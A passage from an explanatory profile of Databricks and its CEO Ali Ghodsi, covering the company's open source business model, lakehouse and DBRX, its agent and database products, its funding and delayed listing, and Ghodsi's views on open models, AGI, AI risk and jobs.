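The founders also had to judge people differently. Early on, they debated whether an office manager needed to know how to program, and settled on HTML, the language of web pages, as a minimum. Ghodsi thinks academics often fail in business because they expect a marketing manager to defend a plan as a researcher would defend a proof, then take over the work when the answer disappoints them. He said he learned to give such people a chance even when his co-founders could not stand them.

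Mathews reports that Databricks had about 500 customers and $21.9 million in annual recurring revenue in 2017, and 5,000 customers and $600 million in revenue by 2021. Average revenue per customer therefore rose from about $7,500 in 2015 to $44,000 in 2017 and $120,000 in 2021, though the three revenue figures may not be measured in quite the same way. This increase fits Ghodsi's explanation, since sales teams are most useful for large contracts. But Spark was also spreading quickly in those years, and it is unclear from these figures how much of the growth came from his decisions and how much from a growing market.

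### Charging for free software

Ghodsi likes to tell a story about customers who recognised the founders in a restaurant and asked for a photograph with them. The next day they refused to pay $100,000 for the product because they could get Spark almost free from Amazon. Anyone may run open source software as a business, and Amazon already had far more customers than Databricks.

Ghodsi argues that an open source company needs two big successes in a row. The first is a free product that spreads around the world and makes the company known. The second is an equally large improvement on it that the company keeps proprietary and charges for. A company that achieves only the first has given its work away to its competitors.

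Senior engineers at Databricks start from a customer problem and publish the core of the solution as open source. The company's programmers promote it to other programmers through talks and meetings. MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects, reached 5 million downloads a month within about two years. Databricks then sells the same software as a service, with the security, reliability and legal compliance that a bank would require. Ghodsi told Goldman Sachs in 2021 that this closed-source part was about 80% of what the company did.

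Databricks also sells a faster engine for existing Spark programs, whose code it did not publish. According to Ghodsi, it runs them about ten times as fast. At that speed, a customer who spends $100,000 a year renting machines for Spark would need only $10,000 worth. If Databricks charged $40,000, the customer would still save $50,000. When some customers objected that they had thought of Databricks as an open source company, Ghodsi offered them a trial so they could measure the saving.

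This arrangement limits what Databricks can charge, because a customer who finds the price too high can run the same programs on free Spark and rent more machines. Investors had doubted that Spark would make money, and Ghodsi partly agrees with them. He does not recommend the model to new companies, regrets publishing some parts of the software, and thinks Snowflake, a competitor with an entirely closed product, had an easier time because it never had to decide what to give away.

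### Selling only through the cloud

Databricks also decided to sell its product only as a cloud service, running on machines that customers rent from a provider such as Amazon. Investors objected to this too, because many companies still kept their data on their own machines and would have to move it to the cloud first.

In return, the company could run and update the software itself instead of supporting a different installation for every customer. It could also see how people used the product, and Ghodsi said its engineers could connect revenue to every click.

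Databricks depends on companies it competes with. Amazon and Microsoft rent out the machines its product runs on, and they also sell their own data services. But both have invested in Databricks, and since 2017 Microsoft has offered the product as part of its own cloud as Azure Databricks. Both companies have a reason to cooperate because they earn money from the machines whichever software a customer chooses.

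### The lakehouse

By about 2020 the company was selling more than a better version of Spark. Large companies usually kept their data in two places, a data warehouse and a data lake. A data warehouse is a database designed for analysis. It answers SQL queries quickly and keeps its tables consistent, but it traditionally stores data in the vendor's own format and handles images, recordings and free text poorly. A data lake is a large collection of files in cheap storage. It can hold any kind of data, and machine learning programs can read it directly, but nothing prevents one program from reading files while another is changing them. Companies had to copy data from the lake to the warehouse, and the two versions could differ.

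Databricks' lakehouse is meant to do both jobs with one set of files. It relies on Delta Lake, an open source project that the company started, which keeps a log of changes next to the data. If a program has to replace 100 files with corrected versions, it writes the new files first and then adds a single log entry recording that they replace the old ones. Queries that start before that entry exists use the old files and later queries use the new ones, so no query gets a mixture, even if the program crashes halfway.

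In November 2020 Databricks added a service for running SQL queries on these files, which put it in competition with the data warehouse vendors. Analysts and machine learning teams could now work from the same data. The oil company Shell, for example, uses Databricks to simulate how many spare parts to stock and to predict when equipment will fail.

One drawback of the system was that customers had to choose the number and size of the machines in each cluster and manage them. A poor choice could waste money or slow queries. Databricks responded with a "serverless" version, in which the company starts, resizes and stops the machines itself.

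Ghodsi's main argument against traditional warehouses is that they lock customers in by making it very expensive to leave. Lakehouse customers keep their files in open formats in their own cloud storage, so other software can read them. This makes the data easier to move, but a company that relies on Databricks' closed services for security or speed would still have to replace those services if it left.

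## Databricks' move into AI and Ghodsi's public views

After the success of ChatGPT, companies that kept their data with Databricks wanted language models that could use it. Beltran (2023) put the number of customers at more than 10,000. Databricks first helped them train their own models and later mostly sold them access to models from other companies.

### MosaicML and DBRX

In 2023 Databricks bought MosaicML, a start-up whose software made it cheaper for companies to train language models on their own data, for $1.3 billion. Within a year the combined team had built DBRX, a general-purpose language model that Databricks released in March 2024. DBRX is open-weight, meaning that Databricks published its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so that others could run and adapt it.

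In an ordinary language model, every parameter helps to process every word. DBRX has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains 16 separate groups of parameters, the experts. For each word or part of a word, a small network scores the experts, passes the word to the four with the highest scores and combines their results. DBRX has 132 billion parameters in total and uses 36 billion at a time. If e is the size of one expert across all layers and s is the part that every word passes through, both in billions, then

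s + 16e = 132 and s + 4e = 36, so e = 8 and s = 4.

DBRX therefore needs about as much arithmetic per word as an ordinary model of 36 billion parameters. It still needs memory for all 132 billion, because the next word may go to different experts. At two bytes per parameter, that is 264 GB, more than any single AI chip could hold at the time. DBRX uses four of its 16 experts for each word, which allows 1,820 combinations. Mixtral, an earlier open-weight model from the French company Mistral, uses two of eight, which allows 28. Databricks found that the finer division improved the results.

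Training cost about $10 million. At its release DBRX led the other major open-weight models on standard tests, including MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and HumanEval, which covers programming:

| Model | Release | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct | December 2023 | 71.4% | 54.8% |
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | 73.0% | 63.2% |
| DBRX Instruct | March 2024 | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | April 2024 | 82.0% | 81.7% |

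DBRX's lead lasted three weeks, until Meta released Llama 3. The new model needed about twice as much computation per word as DBRX, but it was much better and also free. Databricks could not expect to keep up with companies that spent far more on training and gave away the results.

### Supplying other companies' models

Databricks then concentrated on connecting other companies' models to its customers' data. It announced a five-year partnership with Anthropic in March 2025 and a $100 million agreement with OpenAI that September. Both deals let customers use the companies' models inside Databricks. McLaughlin (2025) wrote in *Secret Snowflake AI Revenue Figure Shows Brand-Name LLMs Reign Supreme* that such deals happened because businesses still preferred well-known models to cheaper open ones. By December, Databricks offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside open ones,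 according to TBPN Digest (2025).

Ghodsi told Fortune (2025) that AI with general knowledge had become "a commodity", but AI that understands a company's own data was still very hard to get. In 2025, Databricks introduced two products that follow from this view.

Agent Bricks helps customers build AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. A customer describes a task, such as finding the payment terms in thousands of contracts, and connects the data. Agent Bricks generates test cases, tries different models and instructions, and compares their quality and cost, so the customer can see whether a cheap model is good enough.

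Lakebase is a database for running applications. It handles changes to single records, such as a new order or payment, work that Spark was unsuited to. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks raises $5B more after annualized revenue tops $7B* (2026) describes it as a managed version of PostgreSQL, a widely used open source database. Much of its technology came from Neon, a start-up that Databricks agreed to buy in May 2025 for about $1 billion.

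Ghodsi's case for Lakebase is that agents use databases differently from people. An agent may copy a database, try out a change and delete the copy a minute later. Lakebase suits this because a copy shares all unchanged data with the original and takes up extra space only for what the agent changes. In *Databricks confirms new $100B valuation on $4B ARR* (Bort, 2025), Ghodsi said the share of databases created by agents had risen from 30% to 80% in a year. CEOInterviews.AI's profile of Ghodsi gives a later figure of over 90% for Neon and Lakebase. Both figures are shares of databases created, and many of the agents' databases may be short-lived experiments.

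### How an agent answers a business question

A sales manager for Europe could ask Genie One, Databricks' agent for office workers, which of the company's biggest customers have left in the last ten days. Ghodsi gave nearly the same example question in a Bloomberg interview, *Context Needed to Reach AGI, Says Databricks CEO* (2026). He said that other agents look for a document containing the answer, whereas Genie One computes it from current data, so it can answer even if nobody has written the answer down.

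The agent first has to find out what the question means. "Biggest" could mean revenue or number of users, and "left" could mean cancelling a contract or no longer using the product. Genie Ontology indexes the company's documents and data and the connections between them, which helps the agent find the usual definitions and the right tables. Ghodsi compares it to Google's index of the web. Without such an index, an agent has to open one document after another, which is slow and expensive.

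Genie One then writes a database query. Unity Catalog, the part of Databricks that stores a company's access rules, limits what the query can return. Millward (2026), in *Databricks CEO Predicts 10-Year AI Services Boom For Channel*, mentions two kinds of rule, row filters and column masks. In this example, a row filter removes customers outside Europe and a column mask hides bank details. If the agent works with the manager's permissions, the model never receives the hidden data, so it cannot reveal that data however the manager words the question.

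With Unity AI Gateway, the company can decide which models its staff and agents may use, limit spending on them and send simple questions to cheaper ones. If the manager then wants a small application to track calls to the lost customers, an agent can build one and store its records in Lakebase. Lakewatch, a security product launched in March 2026, searches records of activity for signs of an attack. For example, it could raise an alert if the manager's account suddenly requested thousands of customer files at night.

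These controls do not guarantee a correct answer. If the index contains the wrong definition of a lost customer, the agent will compute a precise but wrong list. The access rules can also mislead the manager, who may mistake a list of three European customers for the worldwide total.

Ghodsi said that scientists at the drug company Novo Nordisk use Genie One to compare groups of patients in obesity studies, which used to take them a long time.

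### Revenue, funding and the delayed listing

Databricks reports its revenue mainly as a run-rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The figures below come from the company's September 2025 and August 2026 announcements, the investment research firm Sacra's profile *Databricks*, and the investor Tunguz.

| Date | Total run-rate | AI products | AI share | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
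| September 2025 | over $4bn | over $1bn | about 25% | over $100bn |
| Around January 2026 | $5.4bn | $1.4bn | 26% | $134bn |
| June 2026 | $6.9bn | $1.7bn | 25% | $134bn |
| August 2026 | over $7bn | not given | not given | $190bn |

Tunguz wrote that AI products were growing faster than the company as a whole, but their share has stayed at about a quarter. AI may still explain much of the company's growth, because agents also create databases and run queries that Databricks counts under other products. But agents are expensive to serve, and CNBC's *Databricks sales growth tops 80%, but margin are shrinking* linked the company's lower profit margins to their growing number.

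In August 2026 Databricks raised $5 billion at a valuation of $190 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Coatue. Its revenue had grown by more than 80% in a year. In *Databricks Closes $5 Billion Round at $190 Billion Valuation*, Stanciuc (2026) calculated that the valuation was about 27 times revenue, compared with 23 times for Snowflake, which was growing much more slowly. She warned that the two multiples are not directly comparable, because a run-rate makes a fast-growing company look larger than its revenue over the past twelve months would.

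On 20 November the Wall Street Journal reported that Databricks was in early talks to raise several billion dollars more at a valuation of about $225 billion. The terms could still change, according to *Databricks valuation talks hit $225bn, nearly 20% above August* (Dina, 2026).

Ghodsi has repeatedly put off taking Databricks public. In October 2023 he had no date to share. In December 2024 the earliest date was 2025 (Garfinkle, 2024, *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi on raising $10 billion, fighting for AI talent*), and a year later Ghodsi said "maybe" to 2026. By June 2026 he was calling it a terrible year to go public. The reason, according to Dina (2026) in *Databricks CEO*, was that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were about to raise more than $200 billion from stock-market investors. Ghodsi then pointed to 2027. In November he said on the All-In podcast that Databricks would go public, but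 that a listing would be a distraction while AI was changing so quickly. Databricks can wait because private investors keep offering it money and it reports taking in more cash than it spends.

### The case for open models

Ghodsi argues for open models mainly on price and choice. He told CNBC in June 2026 that customers want the best models for some work but prefer simple open ones for routine tasks, and that Chinese models are extremely popular with them. In an undated remark, he described the choice as paying $30 million or $1 million. He also expects models to become interchangeable. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Databricks CEO on Unifying Data & AI Agents* (2026), he said that the leading model keeps its lead for only about a month.

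The popularity of open models is consistent with McLaughlin's finding that businesses preferred well-known ones. If an open model costs a thirtieth as much as a closed one, a company could use the open model for 90% of its work and still spend more than three times as much on the closed one.

According to TBPN Digest, Ghodsi said in December 2025 that American start-ups often build products from Chinese open models and sell them under American brands. He predicted that European and US governments would respond by funding their own open models, much as they once funded supercomputers.

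One objection to open-weight models is that nobody can recall them. A company with a closed model can block a user or fix a weakness, but once the parameters are public, anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards and keep using it. The DBRX licence prohibited certain uses, but it could not stop someone who ignored it. Ghodsi's points about price and choice do not address this objection.

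Critics can also point out that the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. Ghodsi answers that most tasks do not need the best model. This is convincing for sorting invoices but not for computer security, where an attacker may have the better model. Ghodsi seems to agree about security. He told Perrigo (2026), who profiled him for TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, "If you're using old weapons, you're dead." Databricks takes part in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's most powerful models for defending their systems.

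Databricks also has a financial interest in models becoming interchangeable, because their prices would fall and more of the profit could go to the company that connects them to customers' data. TBPN Digest describes lower costs for Databricks as one result of the competition between models. Ghodsi may still be right, and his customers also benefit from lower prices, but Databricks' interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who do not sell the same service.

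### Whether AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a disputed term for AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. Ghodsi has said since at least December 2025 that AGI already exists. He repeated this on 16 June 2026 at Databricks' annual conference, where he estimated that only about 5% of the audience agreed.

He relied on a definition that he said his Berkeley lab used in 2009. In the transcript, *Ali Ghodsi, Co-founder and CEO, Databricks kicks off Data + AI Summit* (2026), he does not state the definition, but he supports the claim by saying that leading models scored about 50% on Humanity's Last Exam. The exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, including a problem in advanced geometry that few people could understand. He told Bloomberg the same day that most people who have used these models find them smarter than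 many of their colleagues.

Other definitions are stricter. Fortune (2026) describes a test that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scored 57%. It did very well on knowledge and mathematics but got zero for storing new information over the long term. The overall score is out of date as a measure of current AI, but the unevenness is relevant here. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argues that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills, regardless of how much it already knows.

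Ghodsi attributes the small number of AI agents in offices to a lack of context. A model may contain a great deal of legal knowledge but lack information about which contracts a company has signed, who approves a discount or why a project failed last year. In his view, AI needs this information more than it needs greater intelligence. In another Bloomberg interview, *Ali Ghodsi on AGI*, he complained that everyone was focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that nobody was really working on context.

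Ghodsi's criticism of the laboratories for pursuing more advanced AI is about priorities, so it is compatible with his claim that AGI has arrived. Someone can believe that AI has reached a human level and also that companies would now gain more from connecting it to their data than from making it smarter.

A harder question is whether a lack of context counts as a lack of intelligence. Nobody would call a brilliant new employee unintelligent for not yet knowing how the company works, so on this comparison Ghodsi is right. But the employee learns the job within months by asking questions, watching colleagues and remembering mistakes, whereas Databricks has to build an index before an agent can do something similar. Ghodsi has a strong case if AGI means answering difficult questions at least as well as most people, but if it includes learning a new job without such help, the obstacle he describes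 is evidence that AGI has not fully arrived.

His preferred definition also suits his business, since Databricks sells the context he says is missing. He is more sceptical about the money going into AI. In December 2025 he told Lichtenberg that billions of dollars in funding for companies with no revenue were clearly a bubble (*CEO of a $134 billion software giant blasts companies*, 2025).

### Risk and regulation

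According to CEOInterviews.AI, Ghodsi said in September 2026 that the risk of AI destroying humanity is "close to zero". In an undated remark, he also said leaders have a responsibility not to frighten people without a very good reason.

Ghodsi's view that AGI has already arrived offers little support for such a low estimate. People who worry about extinction are mostly concerned about future systems that are much more capable and less closely supervised, so the safety of today's models is not enough to show that the risk is low. He also expects companies to use hundreds of agents with access to their most important data, which would increase the damage a faulty or hijacked agent could do.

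He takes cyberattacks much more seriously. He said the time between when a software flaw is announced and when it is used in an attack has fallen from years to hours. A company that installs security updates once a month is then exposed for weeks. Perrigo noted that Databricks is itself an attractive target because many companies keep their data there. Ghodsi recommends using the best available AI for defence, and Databricks sells AI-based defence as Lakewatch.

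Ghodsi's clearest remarks on regulation concern its effect on customers. In December 2025 he said that security worries and lawyers checking the rules were slowing AI adoption, and in June 2026 he named security approvals as the main constraint. He was describing a delay for his business, not saying what the law should require.

### Jobs

In June 2026 Ghodsi predicted a ten-year boom in IT services. He said companies now needed consulting and services firms more than before to help them prepare their data and change how they work, although people had expected AI to put those firms out of business. He has also said that AI will take decades to transform society, as electricity did when it replaced steam power. Factories gained relatively little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the machines and the work around them.

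The forecast is plausible for these firms, but it is a poor guide to employment as a whole. Much of their work is meant to let agents take over tasks from people, so services firms could boom while their customers employ fewer people. Ghodsi told Millward that services firms were already taking over entire departments in some deals. He was also speaking to a trade publication for these firms, which help Databricks sell and install its products.

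In 2023 Ghodsi told Beltran that within ten years nobody would be eligible to run a Fortune 500 company without a good knowledge of data and AI.
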